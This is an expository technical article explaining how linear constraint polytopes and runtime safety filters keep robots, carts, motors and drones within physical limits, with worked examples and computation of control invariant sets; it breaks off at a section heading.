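# Constraint polytopes: enforcing linear safety limits on the actions of autonomous and learned controllers

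## What a constraint polytope is and where it sits in a control loop

A constraint polytope is a bounded region with finitely many flat sides, each set by one linear inequality. Control engineers use these regions to specify limits on a machine, such as how far a robot arm may reach, how fast a car may go, or how much torque a motor may deliver. A program running beside the machine's controller checks every command against these limits before the command takes effect, and blocks or changes any that would break them.

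The controller can be almost anything, including a textbook formula, a human operator or a neural network. Neural networks account for much of the current interest because they often perform well but come with few guarantees. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees for each family of learning methods. For model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward without a model of the machine, the entry is "none intrinsic". Any guarantee must therefore come from something added to the controller, such as a checking step with explicit limits.

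### Half-spaces, polytopes and two ways to store them

The points that satisfy the inequality 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 lie on a straight line in the plane or on one side of it. In three dimensions the boundary of a linear inequality is a plane, and in n dimensions it is a flat surface of dimension n − 1. The set of points that satisfy the inequality is called a half-space. In general, a half-space is the set of points x with aᵀx ≤ b, where x is a list of n numbers, a is a list of n coefficients, and b is a number. The vector a is perpendicular to the boundary and points out of the half-space, and b fixes where the boundary lies.

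The intersection of several half-spaces is the set of points that satisfy all their inequalities. If we stack the coefficient lists as the rows of a matrix H and the right-hand sides in a vector h, we can write these inequalities as Hx ≤ h. Mathematicians call any such set a polyhedron and, if it is bounded, a polytope, though some authors allow polytopes to be unbounded. In the plane, polytopes are polygons without dents.

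A polytope has no dents, which means it is convex. The straight segment between any two points in the set also lies in the set. This follows because a polytope is an intersection of half-spaces, every half-space is convex, and intersecting convex sets yields a convex set. If two actions are acceptable, so is any blend of them, and for any unacceptable action there is exactly one closest acceptable action. However, a single polytope cannot express "pass the pillar on the left or on the right", because the average of the two routes goes through the pillar.

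A polytope can also be described by its corners, or vertices. Every point of a triangle is a weighted average of its three vertices, with non-negative weights that sum to one, and the same holds for any polytope and its vertices. In their survey *Polyhedral Control Design*, Houska, Müller and Villanueva (2024) derive the equivalence of the two descriptions from the Minkowski–Weyl theorem. A computer can therefore store either the inequalities or the vertices without losing information.

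The two can differ enormously in size, however. Take the cube −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 in n dimensions. It has 2n facets (its flat sides, one per inequality) but 2ⁿ vertices. In 20 dimensions that makes 40 facets and 1,048,576 vertices. Testing whether a point lies in the cube takes 40 comparisons with the first description; the second needs some 21 million numbers merely to write the vertices down. The imbalance can also go the other way. The set |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1, which is the shape of a cap on the total effort of n motors, has 2n vertices and 2ⁿ facets, as Houska and colleagues note. (With a few auxiliary variables the cap becomes cheap again, so a large facet count need not be the last word.)

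With inequalities, it is easy to test whether a point lies inside the polytope and to combine two sets of limits by joining their lists. Vertices are more useful for generating a point that is certain to lie inside, because any weighted average of them does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses this property in a learned controller. The network outputs the weights, and the weighted average of the vertices is the action. The paper also reports that finding the vertices after intersecting two polytopes can require a lot of computation. Engineers usually receive safety limits as inequalities, with a minimum and a maximum for each quantity, and most methods for enforcing them work with Hx ≤ h directly.

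### States, actions and a model of the machine

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describes it now and is enough to predict what it does next under a given command. The action is that command, which the controller can choose at each decision. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of runtime safety methods, adds a disturbance, which covers outside influences such as wind, changes such as motor wear, and error in the model.

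The simplest model that joins all three is linear and moves in discrete steps:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w

Here x is the current state, u the action, w the disturbance and x⁺ the state one step later. The matrix A describes how the system moves when the action is zero, and B describes what the action adds. Few real machines are exactly linear, but a linear model often works well near one operating condition, with w including the model's error.

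Take a cart on a straight track. Its state is its position p in metres and its speed v in metres per second, and its action is an acceleration a. A wall stands at p = 10 m. The motor and brakes can deliver at most 2 m/s² in either direction, so |a| ≤ 2, and the speed must satisfy |v| ≤ 5 m/s. The controller makes one decision every 0.5 s, and the acceleration stays constant in between. Leaving disturbances aside (w = 0), school physics gives the model:

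p⁺ = p + 0.5v + 0.125a

v⁺ = v + 0.5a

The matrix A has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), and B is the column (0.125, 0.5). The limits on the state are p ≤ 10, v ≤ 5 and −v ≤ 5. These three limits leave the region unbounded as p decreases. Adding a fourth limit well behind the cart, say p ≥ −100, makes the region a rectangle, which is a polytope, without affecting anything near the wall.

Limits on actions and limits on states behave differently. The controller chooses a directly, so checking |a| ≤ 2 means looking at one number. It does not choose p. It can only influence where p will be, through the model, and a limit on the state therefore has to become a limit on the action before a filter can use it. Requiring the next state to satisfy Hx⁺ ≤ h and substituting the model gives

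HBu ≤ h − HAx

which is again a list of linear inequalities, this time in u. The polytope's sides keep their directions as the state changes, but they shift. For the cart, the wall turns into the condition a ≤ 8(10 − p − 0.5v). At p = 2 and v = 2 the right-hand side is 56, far more than the motor can deliver, so the wall has no effect on the choice of action. At p = 8 and v = 4 it is 0, and speeding up would put the cart through the wall within one step.

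Zheng and colleagues show the same shifting in two dimensions. A point sits in a unit square, and each action moves it by (u₁, u₂), where both numbers lie between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most 1.5. These limits stay fixed, but the permitted actions also depend on where the point is. From the centre of the square, they shrink to the box in which each number is at most 0.5. After a move of (0.1, 0.1), the box shrinks to 0.4 on each side.

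### The loop

A safety filter sits between the controller and the machine. On each pass round the loop:

1. Sensors, and the software that interprets them, supply an estimate of the current state.
2. The controller proposes an action.
3. The filter tests the proposal against the limits that apply in that state.
4. If the proposal passes, the machine executes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends a substitute, for instance the closest action that does pass.
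5. The machine moves, time advances by one step, and the loop starts again.

For the cart this happens twice a second. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) uses the same arrangement for autonomous and assisted racing, where the filter applies or modifies the desired input of an arbitrary control algorithm in real time. The filter requires the state, the limits and a model of the machine, but no information about how the controller works or what its task is.

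Hsu and colleagues divide the filter's work into monitoring, which judges the proposed action, and intervention, which alters or overrides it. Both depend on a fallback, a safety-oriented strategy the filter can use if necessary, such as "brake as hard as possible" for the cart. They argue that every safety filter relies on one, explicitly or implicitly. They add that separating the filter from the controller lets a designer build the filter without considering the task, then train or replace the controller without redoing the safety argument, because the controller is in effect operating a machine that cannot enter the forbidden region.

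That last statement holds only to the extent that the filter's inputs are accurate and its output arrives on time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, lists what a filter needs besides correct optimisation: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that exist, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. The filter must also meet the control deadline. Even a flawless check applies to the wrong state if the position is half a second old, because at 4 m/s the cart has since moved two metres.

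Simulink Control Design, a commercial engineering package, includes a ready-made constraint enforcement block. The MathWorks documentation page *Assurance Mechanisms* describes software that computes the modified actions closest to the specified ones while satisfying the constraints and action bounds. The worked examples include reinforcement learning controllers for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

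### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint must hold at every step. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robotic prosthesis, which should never force its user's joint past its range of motion, no matter how much faster the user could walk. The cart's wall is also a hard constraint.

A soft constraint allows violations but penalises them. Suppose the cart carries passengers who dislike accelerations above 1 m/s². The designer would prefer to stay below that limit but would exceed it to avoid hitting a wall. The usual method, which Schoellig and colleagues describe, loosens the limit from g ≤ 0 to g ≤ ε, where ε ≥ 0 is a slack variable, and adds a penalty on ε to the quantity that the optimiser minimises. The penalty typically has a linear term and a quadratic term, and the quadratic term penalises large violations disproportionately. In convex problems, if the linear term has a large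 enough weight, the optimiser returns the same answer as under the hard constraint whenever that constraint can be met, and uses the slack only when it cannot.

A softened limit can still be taken seriously, since the softening may be there only to guarantee that the computation returns an answer when the strict problem has none. But softening makes sense only for limits the machine can physically exceed. Softening |a| ≤ 2 for the cart would let the optimiser plan to brake harder than the cart can.

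Reinforcement learning often uses an even weaker notion, the constrained Markov decision process, which bounds the expected total cost of violations over a run. A policy can satisfy this bound and still crash on some runs.

### Allowed now, unsafe later

When the cart is at p = 8 m with v = 4 m/s, it is two metres short of the wall and below the speed limit, so every inequality on the state holds. But full braking at 2 m/s² stops the cart from speed v in v²/4 metres, which here is 4 m, so it will hit the wall whatever the controller does. Even with full braking, it hits at about 2.8 m/s.

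The discrete steps show how late the problem becomes visible. The table shows two carts that begin at 4 m/s and brake fully from the start.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Position, starting at 6 m | Position, starting at 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7.75 | 9.75 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 9.00 | 11.00 (past the wall) |
| 1.5 | 1 | 9.75 | – |
| 2.0 | 0 | 10.00 | – |

The cart that starts at 8 m still satisfies every limit after half a second, so a filter that checks only one step ahead would approve the first braking action. At the next decision, the wall condition requires a ≤ −10, five times what the brakes can deliver, so the filter has no acceptable action.

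Under full braking, the cart that starts at 6 m stops exactly at the wall. In its starting state, every acceleration between −2 and 2 satisfies the limits one step ahead, but only full braking keeps the cart out of the wall in the long run. If the controller coasts instead, the cart reaches p = 8 and v = 4 one step (half a second) later and can no longer stop before the wall. Even if it brakes fully from then on, the table would show a broken limit three steps after the controller chose to coast.

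Actions that appear to violate no limits can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem underpinning safety-critical control. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not collided with anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Usually, only some of the states that satisfy the limits now allow the machine to keep satisfying them. A filter has to keep the machine within a control invariant set of such states, where every state has at least one permitted action that keeps the machine in the set. Correct limits are therefore necessary but not enough to keep the machine safe.

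### Where the method came from

The ideas behind constraint polytopes are much older than learned controllers. Polytopes became objects of large-scale computation through linear programming, which George Dantzig introduced. It maximises a linear function under linear inequalities, so its feasible region is by definition a polyhedron. Control theorists separately studied sets that a system never leaves once inside. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveyed that literature and listed 178 references. Model predictive control brought optimisation into the control loop. The controller plans several steps ahead under explicit limits, applies the first action, and plans again at the next step. The chemical process industry adopted it widely. Filters that correct the actions of a separate controller came later. Hsu and colleagues credit Wieland and co-workers with the initial development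 of control barrier functions, which restrict how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe region, and Ames and co-workers with refining them. They credit Wabersich and co-workers with the first filters to use tube-based predictive control, which plans with a margin around the predicted path. Those filters handled linear systems with an additive disturbance, the form x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w. The linear case remains appealing because it is simpler to compute. As Schoellig and colleagues explain, a predictive filter for linear dynamics and polytopic limits solves a quadratic program at each step, minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints. With nonlinear dynamics, the same filter has to solve a nonconvex problem.

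## Writing safety requirements as linear inequalities

An engineer has to translate safety requirements from sources such as motor data sheets, battery ratings, floor plans and traffic rules into rows of Hx ≤ h. A filter enforces only those rows, so later stages won't correct an error made here. Most requirements take a line or two of algebra. Curved limits and obstacles take more work, because a polytope can only approximate a curve, and no single polytope covers the free space all around an obstacle.

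### Limits on actions

Each actuator's limits give two rows, one for the maximum and one for the minimum. The cart's limit |a| ≤ 2 becomes a ≤ 2 and −a ≤ 2. With several actuators, these rows define a box. Learned controllers usually stay within such a box without a filter. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) explain in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that common software passes the network's output through the tanh function, whose values stay between −1 and 1, and scales the result to the permitted range.

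A rate limit restricts how much the action can change from one step to the next. If the cart's acceleration may change by at most 1 m/s² per step, the rows are a ≤ a₀ + 1 and −a ≤ 1 − a₀, where a₀ is the previous action. The filter has to store the action it sent, which may differ from the one the controller proposed. Rate limits also delay braking. With this limit, a cart accelerating at 2 m/s² needs four steps, or two seconds, to reach full braking.

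Some limits tie several actuators together. Suppose two motors draw on one battery. Each motor can take up to 2 kW, neither returns power, and the battery can supply 3 kW. If u₁ and u₂ are the two powers in kW, the polytope has five rows:

| Requirement | Row of H | Entry of h |
|---|---|---|
| Motor 1 takes at most 2 kW | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Motor 2 takes at most 2 kW | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Motor 1 returns no power | (−1, 0) | 0 |
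| Motor 2 returns no power | (0, −1) | 0 |
| Battery supplies at most 3 kW | (1, 1) | 3 |

The action (2, 2) is within both motors' limits but overloads the battery by 1 kW. Scaling each output separately cannot prevent this, and Kasaura and colleagues note that tanh does not handle upper bounds on a weighted sum. If the controller commands torques instead of powers, the last row becomes ω₁τ₁ + ω₂τ₂ ≤ 3000, with speeds ω in radians per second, torques τ in newton-metres, and losses ignored. This inequality is still linear in the torques, because the speeds are known when the filter checks the action and are therefore fixed coefficients.

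Rotorcraft have much longer lists of inequalities. An octocopter's rotors produce one thrust and three torques, and the combinations they can deliver form a four-dimensional polytope. *Octocopter Design* (2022) reports 617 inequalities for one design with all motors healthy. The motion planner uses only a few of them, selected to suit the mission. A change of variables can sometimes avoid the long list. The tilting-rotor aircraft in *CBF-Based Control Allocation for Omnidirectional Tiltrotor Aerial Robots* (2026) has six thrust channels for six force and torque components, so the map between them is invertible. The method computes the thrust each channel would need and compares it with that channel's minimum and maximum. The resulting twelve inequalities are exactly equivalent to the original six-dimensional requirement, even with a reserve for disturbances.

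The set of thrusts and torques an aerial robot can produce can shrink in flight. *Physical Interaction and Manipulation of the Environment using Aerial Robots* (2022) criticises methods that treat this set as constant. If the true limits fall below the assumed ones, the commands saturate the motors and the vehicle may become unstable.

### Limits on states

Substituting the model into a state limit turns it into a limit on the next action, as with the cart's wall. Electric motors need the same step. Li, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Industrial Application*, control a motor through its voltage v while keeping its current i below a maximum. Their model predicts the next current as Ai + Bv + g, where g is the effect of the spinning magnets. A row aᵀi⁺ ≤ c on the next current i⁺ therefore becomes

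aᵀBv ≤ c − aᵀ(Ai + g)

which is a row on the voltage. A and g depend on the motor's speed, so the right-hand side needs recomputing at every step.

For a robot joint with speed q̇, speed limit q̇ₘₐₓ and time step δt, the speed limit becomes a bound on the acceleration q̈:

(−q̇ₘₐₓ − q̇)/δt ≤ q̈ ≤ (q̇ₘₐₓ − q̇)/δt

*Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) intersects this interval with the hardware's acceleration limits and with a bound that leaves the joint enough room to brake before its end stop. The braking bound contains a square root, but for a single joint its solutions still form an interval, so two linear inequalities express it exactly. *VRA* (2026) adds the motor's voltage limit, which also becomes a state-dependent bound on acceleration. Without the voltage limit, a command can satisfy every position and speed limit and still exceed what the motor can deliver.

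Action bounds can also express rules that don't come from physics. In *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen write traffic rules as lower and upper bounds on the actions of a learned highway driving policy. These bounds change with the surrounding traffic and can, for example, keep the car out of an occupied lane.

Rows of this kind constrain the state at decision times but not between them. If the cart is exactly at the wall, p = 10, with v = 0.5 and full braking, the model gives p⁺ = 10 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 10. Both samples satisfy the limit, but between them the cart travels about 6 cm past the wall and comes back. Kamath, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing*, acknowledge the same gap in their spacecraft landing method,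 where the action limits hold throughout each step because the action stays constant, but the state limits hold only at the samples.

### Approximating curved limits from inside

The inverter that feeds Li and colleagues' motor can deliver a voltage of limited magnitude in any direction, so the permitted voltages fill a disc. In their study of constrained operation its radius is 325 V. Li and colleagues describe how to replace such a disc with a regular polygon of N sides whose corners lie on the circle. Side number ℓ has the row

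cos(2πℓ/N) v₁ + sin(2πℓ/N) v₂ ≤ 325 cos(π/N)

For an octagon, the right-hand side is about 300 V. The factor cos(π/N) keeps the polygon inside the circle. Without it, the octagon's sides would touch the circle from outside and its corners would reach 352 V, so the filter would allow voltages up to 8% above the limit.

The inner polygon excludes some legitimate actions. Adding sides recovers more of them but also adds inequalities. The last two columns below apply Li and colleagues' formulas to a controller that plans five steps ahead, with one polygon for voltage and one for current at each step.

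| Sides | Reach at the worst points (% of radius) | Area kept | Inequalities | Solver effort (octagon = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 64% | 40 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 92% | 90% | 80 | 1 |
| 16 | 98% | 97% | 160 | 7 |
| 32 | 99.5% | 99% | 320 | 49 |

The effort column assumes a dense solver, whose work grows with the cube of the problem size. Li and colleagues note that sparse and first-order solvers reduce this work. Even so, going from 16 sides to 32 brings very little benefit.

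There is no such simple formula in higher dimensions. To build a polytope inside a cone, Kamath and colleagues spread points evenly over the rim of the cone's end face and take all weighted averages of those points and the tip. The cone is convex, so the polytope stays inside it. They use the polytope for heavy calculations before the flight, where flat sides matter, and suggest using the true cone for the one-step problem during the flight to recover some of the performance lost to the approximation.

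### Boxes, ellipsoids, zonotopes and polytopes

A set of permitted actions can also be stored as an ellipsoid or a zonotope. An ellipsoid is a stretched and shifted ball. A zonotope is a stretched and shifted cube, possibly flattened from a higher dimension. It consists of the points c + Gξ, where c is the centre, the columns of G are the generators, and every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. Every zonotope is symmetric about c, so none can match the battery polytope, which has five sides and no such symmetry. Adding linear equations Aξ = b gives a constrained zonotope, a form that can describe any polytope.

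*Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (2019) compares most of these shapes under the operations most common in control calculations. Kamath and colleagues compare how much computation these operations take for polytopes. In the table, the sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one set and a point from the other.

| Shape | What it can express | Exact and cheap | Inexact or costly |
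|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Separate limits on each quantity | Testing a point; sums | Coupled limits; a rotated box is no longer a box |
| Ellipsoid | Limits on a total magnitude | Testing a point; linear maps | Sums and intersections need approximation; projection is no longer a QP |
| Zonotope | Symmetric polytopes | Linear maps; sums | An intersection is usually not a zonotope; testing a point takes a linear program |
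| Polytope, as inequalities | Any polytope | Testing a point; intersections | Sums and non-invertible maps can take exponential time |
| Constrained zonotope | Any polytope | Linear maps; sums; intersections | Testing a point takes a linear program; descriptions grow with use |

Few representations suit a filter that tests and corrects one action at a time better than inequalities. Constrained zonotopes are most useful in the offline calculations, which chain many sums and intersections. The set descriptions grow with these operations and need to be simplified. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (Raghuraman, 2020) gives ways to replace a set with a simpler one inside it.

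### Obstacles

Suppose a square pillar occupies the region where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. A point is clear of it if x ≤ −1, or x ≥ 1, or y ≤ −1, or y ≥ 1. These four inequalities can't be used as the rows of Hx ≤ h, because the rows must all hold at once and a clear point needs to satisfy only one of the four.

One remedy is to give each row a switch, a variable that is either 0 or 1. The first row becomes x ≤ −1 + M(1 − z₁), where z₁ is its switch and M is a very large number, so the row applies when z₁ = 1 and has no effect when z₁ = 0. The other three rows are changed in the same way, and the constraint z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ ≥ 1 ensures that at least one row applies. A quadratic program with such whole-number variables is a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP), and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of switches.

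The other remedy is to divide the free space into overlapping polytopes and route the vehicle through a chain of them, called a safe corridor. Consecutive polytopes must overlap because the vehicle has to be in both as it passes from one to the next.

### SANDO

*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) uses both remedies in a planner for drones flying without a map among moving obstacles. The planner divides each trajectory into several pieces of equal duration, usually five. It first searches for a rough path, penalising routes that pass close to obstacles. Around each segment of that path, it then builds one polytope per trajectory piece, giving each segment a separate polytope for each time layer.

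The layers differ in how much they enlarge the obstacles. Suppose an obstacle can move at 1 m/s and each piece lasts 0.5 s. SANDO enlarges the obstacle by 0.5 m for the first piece, 1 m for the second, and so on up to 2.5 m for the fifth, plus allowances for the drone's size and position error. A more cautious planner would use 2.5 m throughout and block space that the obstacle cannot reach in time. SANDO enlarges the edges of unobserved space similarly, in case something comes out of it.

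An MIQP then assigns a polytope to each piece and finds the smoothest trajectory that satisfies every row. Each piece is a Bézier curve, which stays within the convex hull of its four control points. If those points lie in a polytope, the whole curve does too, so the constraints also hold between samples, which was not guaranteed for the cart. Kondo and colleagues also solve the equality constraints in advance, which makes each optimisation up to 7.4 times faster.

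They prove that the trajectory is free of collisions under these assumptions:

- No obstacle exceeds a known maximum speed.
- The error in each obstacle's estimated position stays within a known bound.
- The estimated size of an obstacle is never smaller than its true size.
- The drone follows the planned trajectory exactly.
- Any moving obstacle that the tracker has not yet picked up starts entirely inside unobserved space.

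The proof covers one plan at a time. It does not show that another plan will exist when the current one ends, so an obstacle could hit a drone that has stopped to wait.

In simulation, the drone crossed a 100 m forest in which about 65% of the obstacles moved. The table gives the share of runs, out of ten per cell, that reached the goal without a collision. EGO-Swarm2, FAPP and I-MPC are other planners included for comparison, and the I-MPC results use its best setting for each obstacle density.

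| Planner | 50 obstacles | 100 obstacles | 200 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDO, given true obstacle positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with full enlargement in every layer | 90% | 100% | 30% |
| EGO-Swarm2 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| FAPP | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| I-MPC | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| SANDO, relying on its own depth camera | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The time layers clearly matter in the densest forest. But ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 26% (at 95% confidence), so the perfect scores are weaker evidence than the proof. With only a camera, SANDO often detected obstacles too late to avoid them, and this result, in the last row, casts more doubt on claims of safety than any rival's results do. The camera's narrow view made this test harder than flying with the all-round laser scanner that the real drone carries.

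Kondo and colleagues then flew the real drone eighteen times without a collision. Six flights were among static obstacles, with speed limits from 1 to 6 m/s. Twelve were among moving obstacles, four with a single obstacle (in one case a person walking at random) and eight with five obstacles on wheeled platforms. Kondo and colleagues say that the formal guarantee does not strictly hold on the hardware, and the flights did not strictly meet its assumptions. The allowance for position error was 0.3 m, but the measured error averaged 0.29 to 0.43 m in the single-obstacle flights, and the drone strayed from its planned trajectory by a further 0.21 to 0.57 m. In one flight the tracker first reported an obstacle 1.2 s before the closest approach, and 78% of replanning attempts failed over the following 2.5 s. The drone kept to its earlier plan and did not collide.

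### Fitting the coefficients from data

MathWorks' *Constraint Enforcement for Control Design* uses the general form f(x) + g(x)u ≤ c, where f and g may be complicated functions of the state x as long as the action u enters linearly. Engineers can derive f and g from the physics. When they can't write down how an action affects a limit, they can fit f and g to recorded data, using least squares if the functions are linear in the state and a neural network or similar model if they are not.

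Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues applied this approach early on to reinforcement learning in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018). For each quantity to be limited, such as the distance to a wall, they trained a small network with ten hidden neurons to predict how strongly each component of the action changes that quantity in one step. These predictions are the coefficients of one inequality. The training data came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. In four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, the resulting filter prevented all violations during training in each of ten repetitions. Many violations remained when the agent was instead penalised for approaching the walls.

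The result depends on choices that suit those tasks. Dalal and colleagues assumed that at most one limit binds at a time, and they set the limits slightly inside the true walls because a one-step prediction cannot account for inertia. They also found that training on episodes that repeated a single random action lowered prediction errors but weakened the filter's protection, compared with training on data in which the action changed at every step. This is probably because repeating one action reveals little about what a different action would do, which the coefficients have to capture.

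The limits can also be inferred from how people behave. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) simulates alternatives to a demonstrated action and assumes an alternative is forbidden if it would have served the demonstrator's objective better, since otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it. The inference fails if the demonstrator was merely clumsy. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the algorithm choose which demonstrations to request, and it misclassified fewer regions as safe or unsafe than it did with randomly chosen demonstrations. Of these two kinds of misclassification, treating an unsafe region as safe is the dangerous one for a filter.

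### Common errors

A missing row is hard to notice because the software still runs without it. FASTER, an earlier drone planner that Kondo and colleagues used for comparison, applied its speed limit only to the first control point of each trajectory piece. In one test, 38% of the points on its trajectories broke the limit. Applying the limit to every control point removed the violations but lengthened the journey from 8.5 to 11.1 s. Rows can also be missing in constraints for robot arms. The PlaCo software documentation page *Joint-space Half-spaces constraint* warns that limiting each joint separately may not be enough when the arm can hit itself, and shows how to add rows that couple joints, such as r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1.

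Entering a limit in the wrong units often produces an inequality that never binds. The cart's speed limit of 5 m/s is 18 km/h, and a designer who enters 18 into a model in metres per second has in effect removed the limit. A less obvious mistake is to confuse a rate limit per second with a limit per step, which differ by a factor of two when the step lasts half a second. Testing the inequalities on a few states and actions that are known to be safe or unsafe catches most such mistakes.

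If the true limit is convex, an outer approximation can be detected by checking only the vertices of the polytope. If every vertex satisfies the limit, every other point does too, because it is a weighted average of the vertices. The octagon with corners at 352 V fails this test.

Finally, the rows may contradict one another, so that no action is allowed. If the two motors must together supply at least 3.5 kW to climb a slope, no action satisfies both that requirement and the battery's limit. Kamath and colleagues test for an empty set by solving a linear program with no objective. The set is empty if the solver finds no feasible point. A designer can learn more by computing the largest ball that fits inside the set, since a tiny radius means the set is nearly empty. The radius is about 0.88 kW for the original battery polytope. A set with a large radius can still become empty during operation,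 as the cart's did half a second after it started braking at 8 m.

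## Computing the states from which the limits can always be kept

The cart at 8 m ran out of allowed actions because its filter tested only one step ahead. To prevent this, a filter needs the set of states from which the machine can respect its limits forever. Engineers usually compute this set before the machine runs. With a linear model and polytopic limits, a short loop can compute the set, and for the cart a few lines of algebra are enough. With many state variables the loop becomes too slow, so engineers settle for a smaller set that a computer can find.

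### Forward and control invariance

A set of states is forward invariant if the system never leaves it once inside. This definition suits a machine with a fixed controller, because it involves no choice of action. A filter doesn't fix the action in advance, so it needs a control invariant set, in which every state x has at least one permitted action u that keeps the next state, Ax + Bu, in the set. Other actions may take the system out of the set, and the filter has to block those.

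The states in which the cart stands still between p = −100 and p = 10 form a control invariant set, because a = 0 keeps the cart where it is. A filter based on this set would never let the cart move. The full rectangle of limits is too large to be control invariant, because it includes states such as p = 8, v = 4, from which the limits cannot be kept. A filter that interferes as little as possible needs the largest control invariant set within the limits. Exactly one such set always exists, though it may be empty, because any union of control invariant sets is also control invariant.

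*Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) proves that this largest set contains exactly the states from which some strategy can respect the limits for ever, despite bounded disturbances. It also shows that whenever such a strategy exists, a fixed rule that depends only on the current state can keep the system within its limits too.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) defines the safe action set as the actions after which some policy can still satisfy the limits at all later times. These are the permitted actions that lead to a state in S, the largest control invariant set. If S is the set of states x with Hx ≤ h, the condition on the action is HBu ≤ h − HAx, as before, except that H and h now describe S instead of the original limits.

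With a linear model and polytopic limits, the largest set of safe states is convex. Suppose two carts can stay within the limits forever, and a third starts in the state halfway between theirs. If the third cart always applies the average of the other two accelerations, its state stays halfway between theirs and therefore within the limits. A polytope can therefore describe the safe states exactly, unless the set needs infinitely many sides.

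### The backward iteration

The standard algorithm starts with too large a set and cuts it down:

1. Let S₀ be the set of states that satisfy the limits now.
2. Keep only the states in S₀ from which some permitted action leads back into S₀. Call the result S₁.
3. Do the same with S₁ to obtain S₂, and continue until a pass removes nothing.

The set Sₖ contains the states from which the machine can respect its limits now and for the next k steps. Each pass therefore removes only states from which the machine is certain to violate a limit eventually. When a pass removes nothing, every remaining state has an action that keeps the machine in the set, which is the definition of control invariance. If the set becomes empty, the machine will eventually violate a limit from any starting state, and the designer has to relax the limits or fit stronger actuators.

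When the model is linear, every Sₖ is a polytope. The next set is computed from all pairs (x, u) in which x lies in the current polytope, u is a permitted action, and Ax + Bu also lies in the current polytope. These conditions are linear in x and u together, so the pairs form a polytope in a higher-dimensional space. The states that have a suitable action are the projection of this polytope onto the state space, and the projection of a polytope is also a polytope. Projection here means dropping the u coordinates, not replacing an action with the closest safe one.

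Fourier–Motzkin elimination computes the shadow by removing one action variable at a time. It sorts the rows into upper and lower bounds on that variable, and a suitable value exists if no lower bound exceeds any upper bound. For the cart, the wall gives the upper bound a ≤ 8(10 − p − 0.5v), and the brakes give the lower bound a ≥ −2. Both can hold only if −2 ≤ 8(10 − p − 0.5v), which simplifies to

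p + 0.5v ≤ 10.25

This is a new row that does not contain a. The first pass has three upper and three lower bounds on a, which give nine pairs and therefore nine new rows. With the four original limits, there are 13 rows, but seven are redundant, meaning the others already imply them. To test a row, the computer solves a linear program that maximises the row's left-hand side subject to the other rows. If the maximum doesn't exceed the right-hand side, the computer deletes the row.

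### The cart's safe set

Each further pass adds one row near the wall and a matching row at the far end of the track. Assuming full braking gives the same rows without elimination. After k steps at −2 m/s², the cart is at p + 0.5kv − 0.25k², which must not exceed 10. No other sequence of actions keeps the cart further from the wall, so if full braking exceeds this limit, every other sequence does too.

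The last two columns give the value of each row's left-hand side in two states.

| Pass | New row at the wall | Speeds at which it sets the limit (m/s) | p = 8, v = 4 | p = 4, v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | p ≤ 10 | below 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | p + 0.5v ≤ 10.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | p + v ≤ 11 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 12 (fails) | 8 |
| 3 | p + 1.5v ≤ 12.25 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 14 (fails) | 10 |
| 4 | p + 2v ≤ 14 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 16 (fails) | 12 |
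| 5 | p + 2.5v ≤ 16.25 | 4.5 to 5 | 18 (fails) | 14 |

A sixth pass produces p + 3v ≤ 19. The maximum of p + 3v over the current set is 18.75, at p = 3.75 and v = 5, so the new constraint is redundant and the iteration stops. The finished polytope has 14 sides: six at the wall, six at the far end and the two speed limits.

The state p = 8, v = 4 is outside the set. The second pass removes it, because the cart goes beyond the wall on its second step. The state p = 4, v = 4 is inside the set, and a cart that brakes fully from there stops at 8 m.

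These rows also change which actions the filter accepts. At p = 4 and v = 4, substituting the next state into the six wall rows gives a ≤ 0, so the cart may coast or brake but not speed up. If it coasts for one step, it reaches p = 6 with v = 4, where the rows allow only a = −2.

In continuous time, a cart can stop before the wall if p ≤ 10 − v²/4, which has a curved boundary. The six sides touch this curve at speeds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m/s. Between those speeds they run outside it by at most 6 cm, which is the overshoot between samples described in the previous section.

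### When the iteration does not stop

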